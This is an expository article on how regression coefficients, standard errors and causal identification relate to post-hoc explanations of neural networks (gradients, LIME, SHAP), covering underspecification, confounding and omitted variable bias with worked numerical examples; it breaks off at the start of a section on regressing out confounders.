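# Causal inference and statistical uncertainty in explanations of deep neural networks

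## What a regression coefficient and its standard error tell us

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what would happen to an outcome if someone changed one of its causes. Statistical uncertainty is how far a number computed from a limited sample may be from the number the analyst wants to know. Statisticians have long used linear regression for both. A deep neural network is a much more flexible fitted model, but it has too many parameters for anyone to read one by one. Researchers have therefore built methods that describe a trained network from the outside, often by giving each input a score for its part in a prediction. How far these scores can be read like regression coefficients depends on what a coefficient means and under which assumptions.

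### The fitted line and its interval

Linear regression approximates an outcome by a weighted sum of inputs. With an outcome $Y$ and two inputs $X$ and $Z$, the model is

$$Y = a + bX + cZ + \text{error}$$

and the weights $b$ and $c$ are its coefficients. The usual way to choose them, ordinary least squares, minimises the sum of squared gaps between observed and fitted outcomes. The coefficient $b$ is then the difference in fitted $Y$ between two cases that lie one unit apart in $X$ and have the same $Z$. That is a fact about a fitted line, and nothing causal has entered it so far.

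A second sample from the same population would give a slightly different $b$. The standard error estimates the standard deviation of $b$ across such samples. With one input and $n$ independent observations, it is roughly $s / (s_X \sqrt{n})$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $s_X$ is that of $X$, so quadrupling the number of observations halves it. The usual 95% confidence interval is $b$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 95% refers to the interval's coverage, which is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the estimand, the exact quantity the claim is about. It describes the procedure over many samples, since any single interval either contains the estimand or doesn't.

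### Three steps that regression runs together

An analyst defines the estimand before using any data. *Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice* (2026) defines it as a function $\Psi$ of the population distribution $P_0$. Someone who knew $P_0$ could compute $\Psi(P_0)$ without any statistical inference. The data do not determine the choice of $\Psi$. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the example of an oncology dataset, which can be used to make claims about survival, disease progression, time on treatment, or a comparison with an external control group.

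The next step, identification, requires no sample. It means showing that the assumptions and the distribution of the observable data determine the estimand uniquely. If two different causal effects are both compatible with the same infinite dataset, identification has failed, and refining the estimation will not fix it. The last step is estimation. An estimator is a rule, such as least squares, that turns a finite sample into a guess at the estimand, and the standard error applies only to this step.

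Textbook regression tends to merge the three. The analyst writes down a model, and its coefficient becomes the target because it is in the model. *Demystifying statistical learning based on efficient influence functions* (2021) objects that in medicine, psychology and economics people often pick a model because it is simple and convenient, whereas standard theory assumes that scientific knowledge justified the model in advance and that the analyst then sticks to it. It proposes defining the estimand without reference to any such model. *A Causal Roadmap for Generating High-Quality Real-World Evidence* (2023) similarly recommends stating the causal quantity first, then looking for the quantity computable from the observed data that comes closest to it. It identifies several drawbacks to using a regression coefficient for this, even when the regression model is correct.

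### When the coefficient is a causal effect

The potential outcomes framework defines a causal effect without reference to any model. In the Infant Health and Development Study of 1985 to 1988, researchers randomly assigned some premature children to an intensive child care programme and later measured the cognitive test scores of all the children in the study. Each child has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$, the score with the programme, and $Y(0)$, the score without it. The effect for that child is $Y(1) - Y(0)$, which nobody can observe because each child either receives the programme or does not. The average over all children, $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, is the average treatment effect. Random assignment makes the difference in mean scores between the two groups an unbiased estimate of this average.

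Without random assignment, the same comparison can mislead. In *A Primer on Deep Learning for Causal Inference*, Koch, Sainburg and colleagues (2023) imagine a version of the study in which affluent parents buy good child care more often and also breastfeed more, and breastfeeding is associated with higher scores independently of child care. Income is then a confounder, a variable that affects both the input of interest and the outcome.

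We can still identify the average effect under three assumptions. The first is no unmeasured confounding, which means that among children with the same values of the measured variables, who gets the programme is independent of the potential outcomes. The second is overlap, which requires every value of the input being compared to occur at every value of the other variables. If no poor family got the programme, we have no data on what it would do for poor children, and a regression fills the gap by extrapolating. The third is consistency, under which a treated child's observed score is that child's $Y(1)$ and one child's treatment doesn't affect other children's scores.

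Even then, a coefficient equals the average effect only if the regression also has the right functional form. Koch and colleagues point out that a linear regression on the treatment and the covariates returns the average effect if the effect is the same for everybody, or if everybody has the same chance of treatment. They call both assumptions improbable. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) also warn in *Long Story Short* that linear models can mislead when effects vary.

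A regression coefficient can differ from the average effect even when there is no missing confounder and no sampling error. Suppose there are two equally large groups of children. In the first, half the children get the programme and it adds 1 point to their scores; in the second, a tenth get it and it adds 5 points. The average effect across all the children is 3 points. A regression of score on programme and group weights each group's effect by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of treatment. The weights are 0.25 and 0.09, so the coefficient is an average weighted towards the first group, about 2.06 points.

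### A missing variable and a growing sample

Now suppose the functional form is right and a confounder is missing. Let nature produce the outcome by

$$Y = 2X + 3Z + \text{noise}$$

and let $Z$ also influence $X$, in such a way that the mean of $Z$ among cases with a given $X$ is $0.5X$. Someone who raised $X$ by one unit and left $Z$ alone would raise $Y$ by 2, so the causal effect is 2. An analyst who never measured $Z$ regresses $Y$ on $X$ only. The mean of $Y$ at a given $X$ is $2X + 3(0.5X)$, and the slope is 3.5.

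Econometricians call the regression with $Z$ the long one and the regression without it the short one. The difference between their slopes is the omitted variable bias, the part of an estimated effect that belongs to a variable left out of the model:

$$b_{\text{short}} = b_{\text{long}} + c\,\delta$$

Here $c$ is the coefficient of the omitted variable in the long regression, and $\delta$ is the slope from regressing the omitted variable on the included one, as in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024). In the example, the bias is $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, but in general it can have any size and either sign. If each unit of $Z$ had lowered $Y$ by 6, the short slope would have been $-1$, making a helpful treatment look harmful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the formula to Cochran in 1938, with a special case in Fisher in 1925, and notes that the sample version is pure linear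 algebra.

The bias is zero if either factor is zero, even when the omitted variable is a strong confounder. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct a case in which a hidden variable $U$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, determines the treatment completely as $U^2$ and also enters the outcome directly. Because $U$ and $U^2$ are uncorrelated, $\delta$ is zero and omitting $U$ does not bias the coefficient. For ordinary data, *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009) finds that the link between the omitted variable and the treatment matters more to the bias than the omitted variable's power to explain the outcome, although regression analyses less often include a measure of that link.

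To calculate the standard error in this example, suppose $X$ has a standard deviation of 1, $Z$ equals $0.5X$ plus an independent normal part with standard deviation 1, and the noise is normal with standard deviation 4. In the short regression, the error is the noise plus three times the independent part of $Z$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{16 + 9} = 5$ and the standard error is about $5/\sqrt{n}$.

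| Sample size | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Share of intervals containing 3.5 | Share containing the causal effect, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.52 to 4.48 | 95% | 15% |
| 400 | 0.25 | 3.01 to 3.99 | 95% | practically none |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 3.40 to 3.60 | 95% | none |

When the regression omits $Z$, more data narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value for the causal effect. The interval covers the slope of the short regression at exactly the nominal rate, whatever the sample size, but its coverage of the causal effect is poor at 100 observations and essentially zero at 400. The standard error does not reflect this failure because it measures only estimation error, and the failure is one of identification. At 100 observations, the standard error is 0.50 in the short regression and would be about 0.45 in the long regression, which includes $Z$.

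When nobody can measure the confounder, economists often look for an instrument, which is a variable that shifts $X$, affects $Y$ only through $X$, and shares no causes with $Y$. A lottery for places in a programme is a standard example. If winning raises $X$ by 1 on average and leaves $Z$ unchanged, then $Y$ rises by 2 among the winners, and dividing the change in $Y$ by the change in $X$ gives the causal effect without observing $Z$. If effects differ between people, the ratio describes the people whose $X$ the instrument changes, who may not be the people the study set out to learn about. *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables* (2025) therefore distinguishes three estimands for each published study it examines: those of the research objective, the statistical analysis and the authors' interpretation of the result.

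### A network as a fitted function

A feedforward neural network is also a fitted function, only with many more weights. Each of its units, or neurons, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, for example $\sigma(u) = \max(0, u)$. The neurons stand in layers. The first layer works on the raw inputs, each later layer works on the outputs of the layer before it, and the last one produces the prediction. With a single layer of $K$ neurons between input and output, a "hidden" layer, the whole network is

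$$f(x) = a + \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\, \sigma(w_k \cdot x + c_k)$$

Koch and colleagues note that a neural network without its hidden layer is a generalized linear model, the family that includes linear regression. A deep network has several hidden layers. A network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each already has 11,301 weights, counting the constants, and large networks have billions. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps that reduce the prediction error on the training data. The result is a function $f$ that anyone with access can evaluate at any input, but none of its weights plays the role that $b$ plays in a regression.

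### Three post-hoc explanations

A post-hoc explanation describes a trained model without changing it. Many such explanations are attributions, which score each input for its part in an output. Three kinds of attribution recur throughout the literature.

The gradient explanation is the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_j$ at the input being explained. It measures how fast the output changes when feature $j$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) used these local gradients to explain classifiers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to image networks, motivated by the linear model, in which a class score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. Close to a particular image, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates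 a deep network's nonlinear score by a weighted sum whose weights are the derivatives. One backward pass computes all of them.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, gets a local linear model by regression instead of calculus. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed the recipe. Make many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. Ask the model for its output on each copy. Weight the copies by their closeness to the original, and fit a simple linear model $g$ to the answers by minimising

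$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

together with a limit on the number of inputs in $g$. Here $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness weight and $z'$ is a list of zeros and ones that records which parts of the original the copy $z$ retains. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

"Why Should I Trust You?: Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" gives an example in which a classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME traced one of its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. LIME fits its regression to the classifier's answers, so the coefficients describe the classifier rather than religious belief, and here they exposed the classifier's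 reliance on irrelevant words.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players. For a prediction, the players are the inputs. Start with all of them hidden and reveal them one at a time, noting how much the expected output changes when input $i$ appears. That change depends on what was visible already, so average it over all $M!$ orders of the $M$ inputs:

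$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{R} \bigl[ v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R) \bigr]$$

In this formula, $S_R$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in the order $R$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are visible. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the resulting scores SHAP values. Their sum over all inputs equals the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

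### The linear case, where they agree

Suppose the model being explained is linear, $f(x) = a + \sum_j b_j x_j$. The gradient for input $j$ is $b_j$ at every point. A LIME-style regression on the raw inputs also returns $b_j$, because the model's outputs lie exactly on a plane and the regression recovers that plane however it weights points by closeness. LIME's standard software for tabular data first sorts each input into bins, which changes the scale of the scores. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that these scores are proportional to the coefficients, with zero for any input the model ignores, apart from sampling noise.

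For the SHAP value, revealing $x_j$ replaces its mean $\mu_j$ by its actual value, and in a linear model that shifts the output by the same amount in every order. The result is

$$\phi_j = b_j (x_j - \mu_j)$$

so the coefficient is still there, now multiplied by the distance of the input from its mean. Lundberg and Lee state this for independent inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show that it survives correlation between the inputs if the hidden inputs vary without regard to the visible ones. If one instead lets a visible input inform the guess about a hidden one, correlated inputs share credit. Their example has coefficients 1, 2 and 3, means of zero, and a case where every input equals 1. Independent inputs receive 1, 2 and 3. With a correlation of 0.8 between the last two, the formula gives 1, 2.4 and 2.6. So even for a straight line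 the Shapley value needs a decision about what "hidden" means.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, checked the linear case with a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from World Health Organization data. At 100 test points, the plain gradient recovered the regression weights. LIME and a common method for computing SHAP values recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs, which is the expression above with zero in place of the mean. For a linear model, the slopes from the first family of methods can be converted into the contributions from the second, and vice versa.

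The conversion fails once the function is nonlinear. Take $f(x) = x_1 x_2$, with independent inputs that average zero, at the point $(2, 1)$. The gradient is $(1, 2)$, but the SHAP values are $(1, 1)$. LIME's coefficients match the gradient if it nudges the inputs slightly in all directions, and match the SHAP values if it switches the inputs on and off and weights each combination equally. None of these results is a mistake. Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods, including these three, all fit a simple function to the model but differ in the neighbourhood and the measure of error they use. They also prove that if the model is not itself in the class of simple functions being fitted, no explanation can be faithful in every neighbourhood.

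Even when the explanations agree, they describe only the fitted model $f$. In the short regression above, the fitted line in a large sample is $3.5X$, so the gradient is 3.5, and if $X$ has mean zero, the SHAP value for a case with $X = 2$ is 7. Both describe the fitted line exactly but overstate the causal effect of $X$ on $Y$, which is 2 per unit, or 4 for this case. If the regression included $Z$, the coefficient of $X$ would explain the model, estimate the causal effect and be the centre of a valid confidence interval. A network has no such coefficient, and its explanations vary with the input and the method. Anyone explaining a network therefore has to establish which quantity the explanation estimates, what would make that quantity a causal effect, and over which repetitions an interval around it is supposed to hold.

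## What an explanation describes: weights, a trained model, a training procedure or the world

Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict complications after surgery, and an explanation gives blood pressure a high score. That score could describe the network's weights, the predictions of this one network, the networks that the hospital's training procedure tends to produce, or patients. These readings have different estimands, and they differ in what kind of repetition would change the score.

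| Target | Example of a claim | What changes in a repetition |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The weight from blood pressure to hidden unit 7 is 0.4 | Training data and random seed |
| One trained network | This network predicts more risk when blood pressure goes up | Only the sampling inside the explanation method |
| The training procedure | Networks trained this way usually rely on blood pressure | Training data and random seed |
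| The population | Patients with higher blood pressure have more complications than otherwise similar patients | Training data and random seed, around a fixed truth |

A model target is a property of one trained network, and a population target is a property of the process that generated the data. Causal effects are also population targets, but they require the additional assumptions from the previous section.

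### The weights

A network with one hidden unit, incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $v$ computes $f(x) = v\max(0, wx)$, where $\max(0,u)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. With $(w,v) = (2,3)$, the output is $6x$ for positive $x$ and zero otherwise. The weights $(6,1)$ give the same output, as does any other pair of positive numbers whose product is 6. The average of the two pairs is $(4,2)$, which gives $8x$ for positive $x$, so averaging the weights of two networks that fit perfectly can produce a network that fits badly.

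The hidden units in a layer can also be reordered without changing the function the network computes. A layer of 25 units has $25!$ possible orders, about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$.

Rescaling breaks the usual standard errors. These come from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. Its inverse, divided by the sample size, approximates the variances of the estimates. For a regression with normal noise of variance $s^2$, the matrix is the average product of the derivatives of $f$ with respect to the weights, divided by $s^2$. At $(2,3)$ these derivatives are $3\max(0,x)$ and $2\max(0,x)$, so

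$$I = \frac{E[\max(0,x)^2]}{s^2}\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 6 \\ 6 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is $9 \times 4 - 6 \times 6 = 0$, so the matrix has no inverse. If $w$ rises by two tiny steps while $v$ falls by three, the product stays the same to first order, and no amount of data can reveal the change. The data do determine the product, with a standard error of 0.1 for standard normal $x$, $s = 1$ and 200 observations.

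An analyst can remove some of this freedom by convention, for instance by fixing the size of the incoming weights and sorting the units. Redundant units are harder to deal with. *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) discusses a true function that needs one hidden unit and a fitted network that has two. The spare unit can have an outgoing weight of zero and any incoming weights, or both units can have the same incoming weights and divide the outgoing weight between them in any proportion. *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki) calls such places in weight space singularities, and the information matrix degenerates there.

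There is nevertheless a parametric theory of network weights. White reviewed its statistical tools in 1989 (*Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*), and his large-sample results from that period can yield significance tests for weights. The standard argument approximates the loss near its minimum by a quadratic function and inverts the matrix of second derivatives, which requires an isolated minimum and an invertible matrix. Shen and colleagues point out that White and Racine (2001), in work of this kind, assumed that the true parameters are unique and, implicitly, that the analyst knows the number of hidden units. Neither assumption is plausible when the analyst chose the network's size by trial and error.

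A flexible model may have to be non-identifiable. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) compares logistic regression on one input, $\sigma(\alpha + \beta x)$, with the one-unit network $\gamma + \delta\,\sigma(\alpha + \beta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. The network has only two more parameters, but when $\delta$ is zero, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can take any value without changing the output. If the input is standard normal and the chance of a positive outcome depends on it weakly and symmetrically around zero, the best logistic regression predicts one half for every input. The best network, even one this small, beats a constant prediction whenever the outcome depends on the input. The paper also proves that a broad class of smooth models with identifiable parameters must miss some relationships entirely. These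 results concern the best possible fit, which training may not find.

### The function one network computes

Rescaling and reordering the weights don't change the function, so they don't change its gradients, LIME coefficients or SHAP values either. For example, the weights $(2,3)$ and $(6,1)$ both give a slope of 6 at every positive $x$. But scores computed directly from the weights can change. *Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) raises this objection to an older randomization test that measures an input's importance by the weights on its connections.

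A computer can calculate a trained network's gradient for a given patient with no statistical error. LIME and most SHAP software have sampling error because they randomly sample altered copies of the input or orderings of its features, but more computing time can make that error as small as needed. An average score over patients depends on which patients the analyst includes. None of these calculations requires an assumption about how the data arose.

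The price is that the resulting interval may be very narrow and still say little about anything except this one network.

### Two copies of one input

Suppose a table records the same temperature in two columns, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the outcome is $2X_1$ plus noise. The models $2X_1$ and $X_1 + X_2$ make identical predictions for every case that can occur, but their gradients are $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$. A third model, $5X_1 - 3X_2$, makes the same predictions and has a negative gradient for the second column.

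Linear regression warns the analyst. With an exact copy, the least-squares equations have no unique solution, and software either reports an error or drops a column. With a near copy, the standard errors explode. If the inputs have correlation $\rho$, the variance of each coefficient grows by the factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$. Take 10,000 observations, with inputs and noise of standard deviation 1:

| Correlation between the inputs | Standard error of each coefficient | Standard error of their sum |
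|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 0.224 | 0.010 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.010 |

The sum is well determined throughout. Only its division between the two inputs is uncertain, and the standard errors show that.

Training a single network produces no such warning. Training stops at one of the equally good functions, the test error is low, and the explanation gives $(2,0)$ or $(1,1)$ to any number of decimals. Retraining might reveal the problem or hide it. Suppose we train the linear model $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ by gradient descent. The two inputs are identical, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and the difference $w_1 - w_2$ stays where it started. If the initial weights are random with standard deviation 0.1, the final $w_1$ will be close to 1 in every run, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. This spread reflects only the size of the initial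 weights, because the data do not determine the split. Someone who looked at a hundred runs would wrongly conclude that the data favour an even split.

Exact copies are rare, but near copies are common in genetics, where neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from the UK Biobank, a large health database. Each predictor used one variant from every cluster of highly correlated variants, with a different selection each time. The predictors performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied much more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. The choice of variants therefore matters in a new population, even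 though the original data provided almost no basis for making it.

### Other networks that training could have given

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error on held-out data from the training distribution. One can write the set of near-equally good models as

$$\{f : L(f) \le L_{\min} + \varepsilon\}$$

where $L(f)$ is the expected loss, $L_{\min}$ is the smallest loss in the model class and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the analyst has to choose. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) and others study such collections under the name "Rashomon sets". An explanation then has a range over the set, and in the example of the copied input that range is the whole real line.

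Networks with nearly equal accuracy can compute quite different functions. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, varying only the random seed. Mean accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Even on the ordinary images, two of these networks disagreed about 16% of the time on average.

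Their language experiment comes closer to an explanation. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, from scratch with five random seeds, then fine-tuned each version with 20 further seeds to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. They then measured how much closer each model placed a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". This measures how the output responds to one changed word. Across professions, the correlation between this difference and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds. A researcher who had trained only one model could therefore have reported either a weak or a strong reliance on gender stereotypes and been correct about that model.

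Varying the random seed reaches only some of the good models. D'Amour and colleagues describe their ensembles as a conservative indicator, and their simplest example shows why. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at a rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the duration of an infection. The early data determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ individually. Fitted pairs that match the early data equally well can predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart, and the pair that training returns depends on the starting value for $D$. Changing the distribution of starting values changes the distribution of forecasts, even when the data stay the same. The spread of an explanation across seeds therefore describes the training procedure, including its arbitrary settings. It is useful for deciding whether to trust the procedure, but it doesn't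 measure how much the data leave undetermined.

Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, prove that the Shapley values of an averaged ensemble equal the average of its members' Shapley values. The same holds for gradients, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. An ensemble's explanation therefore estimates the mean explanation of the training procedure, and the ensemble itself could also be deployed.

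### Where the variation comes from

Four sources of randomness affect an explanation score. Perturbation sampling is the explanation method's random choice of altered inputs or orders. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. The training sample is the set of cases that happened to be available for training. If the analyst averages the score over several cases, those cases are the evaluation sample.

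As an example with invented numbers, suppose that an input's average score is 10 and that the four sources contribute independently to the score's variance.

| Source | Variance (invented) | Running total | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation sampling | 1 | 1 | More computing time for the explanation |
| Evaluation sample | 2 | 3 | More cases to explain |
| Seed | 4 | 7 | Averaging over more trained networks |
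| Training sample | 9 | 16 | More training data |

Counting only perturbation sampling gives an interval of $10 \pm 2.0$, which is valid for this network on these cases. Extending the claim to new cases widens the interval to $10 \pm 3.4$. It widens to $10 \pm 5.2$ for the average network that this dataset would give under other seeds, and to $10 \pm 7.8$ if the claim also covers other training samples. All four intervals have 95% coverage, each for a different estimand. Training ten networks and averaging their scores on the same evaluation cases would cut the seed variance to 0.4 and the perturbation variance to 0.1, but the total variance would fall only from 16 to 11.5.

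We have to vary the seed and the training sample separately to tell their effects apart. If we train five networks on each of many independent datasets, the variance among networks trained on the same dataset estimates the seed variance, here 4. The variance between the datasets' averages estimates the sample variance plus a fifth of the seed variance, here $9 + 0.8$. In practice there is usually only one dataset, so we have to resample it to approximate drawing new data.

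Shaikhina and colleagues retrained models with both new initial states and new subsets of the training data. On census data, the variance of the exact Shapley value for age across 30 boosted-tree models was about six times higher for cases where the models' predictions differed unusually widely than for other cases. This is partly because Shapley values add up to the prediction minus an average, so models whose predictions differ must also differ in some of their Shapley values. For neural networks, however, the variance of SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over noisy copies of an input, was practically the same in both groups.

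### The regression function behind the data

The population regression function is the mean outcome at each input value, $f_0(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$. It does not depend on a seed, a sample or an architecture. If we treat the network as an estimate of $f_0$, it no longer matters that different weights can give the same function, because they give the same estimate. Horel and Giesecke use this approach to construct a test on network gradients, and Shen and colleagues use it to derive a normal approximation for the average gap between the fitted and the true function.

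Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and requires the number of units to grow very slowly with the sample size $n$. In their simulations of the normal approximation, they let it grow as $n^{1/8}$, or about two units at 500 observations. Such theory does not automatically cover a deep network with billions of weights.

Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, use the set of near-equally good models instead. Let $L_n$ be the average loss on the training data. Assume that the model class contains the true model $f^*$, and that with probability at least 95% the training loss of every model in the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of its expected loss. For any other model $f$ in the class we then have

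$$L_n(f^*) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \le L(f) + \varepsilon \le L_n(f) + 2\varepsilon$$

so the true model is among those whose training loss is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. The explanations of all these models together contain the true explanation with at least 95% probability. With copied inputs this interval would be enormous, which is the warning that a single network failed to give. The guarantee has a cost, since for very flexible networks the available bounds on $\varepsilon$ can be too loose to exclude much, and searching the whole set is a hard optimisation problem. Marx and colleagues therefore also propose Bayesian and conformal intervals, which use prior information to get narrower results.

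Importance scores can mislead even when the model is refitted many times. In a simulation by Marx and colleagues, the outcome depended on only one input, which was highly correlated with a second. They refitted a linear model to 100 subsamples of the dataset, and the scores consistently understated the importance of the input that mattered. This is probably because the subsamples share the chance errors of the dataset they came from, so their scores cluster around those the full dataset would give.

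When one input is an exact copy of the other, even an infinite sample does not identify the partial derivative of $f_0$ with respect to $x_1$. The data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, where $f_0$ equals $2x_1$. Changing $x_1$ alone means moving off the line, where $f_0$ has no value because no such case exists. Only the combined effect of moving both inputs together is identified. This is the failure of overlap from the previous section, and D'Amour and colleagues make the same connection for underspecified networks in general.

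### True to the model or true to the data

Methods for computing Shapley values also disagree when one input is a copy of the other. For the model $2X_1$, with mean-zero inputs and the case $(1,1)$, the scores are $(2,0)$ if the method draws hidden inputs independently of the visible ones. For the model $X_1 + X_2$, they are $(1,1)$. If the method instead uses the visible input to infer the hidden one, revealing either input first raises the expected output from 0 to 2, and revealing the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders then gives $(1,1)$ for both models. Even with only two inputs, the scores for $2X_1$ depend on whether explanations should be true to the model or true to the data, a question Chen and colleagues raised.

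The argument for describing the model is strongest in an audit. Suppose $X_1$ is income and $X_2$ is a protected characteristic that tracks income perfectly in the data. If a bank's network ignores $X_2$, the explanation should give $X_2$ a score of zero, and an auditor can check this by changing $X_2$ and seeing that the output stays the same. An explanation that gives $X_2$ half the credit would wrongly imply that the bank uses it. The network's function also determines what happens when the correlation breaks down, as the example of the genetic predictors showed. For an applicant with $x_1 \neq x_2$, the models $2X_1$ and $X_1 + X_2$ give different outputs.

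A scientist who uses the network to learn about patients or the climate has the opposite complaint. An accident of training decided whether the network computes $2X_1$ or $X_1 + X_2$, and an explanation that distinguishes the two presents this accident as a finding. The explanation also relies on the network's outputs for combinations of inputs that never occur, which the data did not constrain. Marx and colleagues use a climate example to distinguish asking how a model of surface temperature depends on carbon dioxide emissions from asking how emissions explain surface temperature. A near-optimal model can be enough to answer the first question while revealing little about the second.

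The auditor and the scientist are both right about their own estimands, so the choice should depend on the purpose of the explanation. Respecting the correlations does not turn a model target into a population target, because the scores $(1,1)$ still explain the fitted function. If the network had wrongly learned $3X_1$, the scores would be $(1.5, 1.5)$. Connecting them to the population would require an argument that the network is close to $f_0$, with an interval for the remaining error.

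They do not become causal either. If $X_1$ is a patient's temperature and $X_2$ is a copy of it in a second column, editing the second column has no effect on the patient, however much credit that column receives. The same limit applies when no input is a copy and the network has learned $f_0$ perfectly, because a missing confounder distorts the slope of $f_0$ as it distorted the short regression.

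## Control variables and omitted variable bias in neural networks

The omitted variable formula for linear regression has a counterpart for functions. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, assume that the mean outcome is a sum of two functions,

$$E[Y \mid X, Z] = \beta_0 + f_X(X) + f_Z(Z)$$

where $X$ is the network's input, such as an image, and $Z$ is a list of covariates that the analyst has measured. Both functions average zero over the population. The function $f_X$ is the direct effect of $X$, in the sense of its contribution to the mean outcome when $Z$ stays fixed.

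A flexible network trained on $X$ alone to minimise squared error approaches the mean of $Y$ at each value of $X$ if it has enough data. To find that mean, take the equation above and average it over the values of $Z$ that occur with a given $X$. The first two terms don't change in this average, which gives

$$E[Y \mid X] = \beta_0 + f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) \mid X]$$

The last term is the omitted variable bias. In the earlier example with $Y = 2X + 3Z$, it is $1.5X$, so the network learns $3.5X$, the same result as the short regression.

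Omitting a variable can also bias a neural network when it would not bias the slope of a linear regression. Suppose $Y = 2X + 3Z$ plus independent noise, where $X$ is standard normal and $Z$ is $X^2 - 1$ plus independent noise. $X$ and $Z$ are uncorrelated, so a linear regression of $Y$ on $X$ alone still finds a slope of 2. A flexible network trained on $X$ alone learns $2X + 3(X^2 - 1)$, where the squared term is entirely due to the omitted $Z$.

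### Brain scans, sex and alcohol

Pfeuffer and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the task of predicting alcohol misuse from brain scans, which Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022) studied in *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*. Sex correlates with misuse through social and behavioural factors, and a network can infer sex from a scan, so it will assign a higher risk to any male-looking brain, even one with no drinking-related changes.

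For example, suppose that half the people are men and that being male adds 10 percentage points to the risk, whatever the scan looks like. Then $f_Z$ is $+5$ for men and $-5$ for women. If 95% of people with a certain kind of scan are men, the bias for that scan is $0.95 \times 5 - 0.05 \times 5 = 4.5$ points. The same 4.5 points are added to the predicted risk of a woman with such a scan. Deleting the sex column from the dataset doesn't remove the bias, because the network never used that column.

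A covariate can also act through the image. Age changes the brain, and some of those changes may affect the risk of misuse. This mediated part, $E[f_X(X) \mid Z]$, belongs to $f_X$ and isn't omitted variable bias. Subtracting it leaves the residual effect,

$$f_X^{\text{re}} = f_X(X) - E[f_X(X) \mid Z]$$

A medical researcher may want to keep the mediated part because it describes how the brain relates to the disorder, while someone concerned with fairness may want to remove it.

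The word "effect" needs some care here because drinking can change the brain, a direction Park, Zhang and colleagues (2018) considered in *Alcohol use effects on adolescent brain development*. Controlling for sex and age doesn't establish the direction of causation.

### Removing the correlation after training

Many methods control for confounders by trying to make a network's predictions or internal features uncorrelated with $Z$. The simplest, often called regressing out, trains the network without $Z$ and then subtracts the part of its output that $Z$ predicts.

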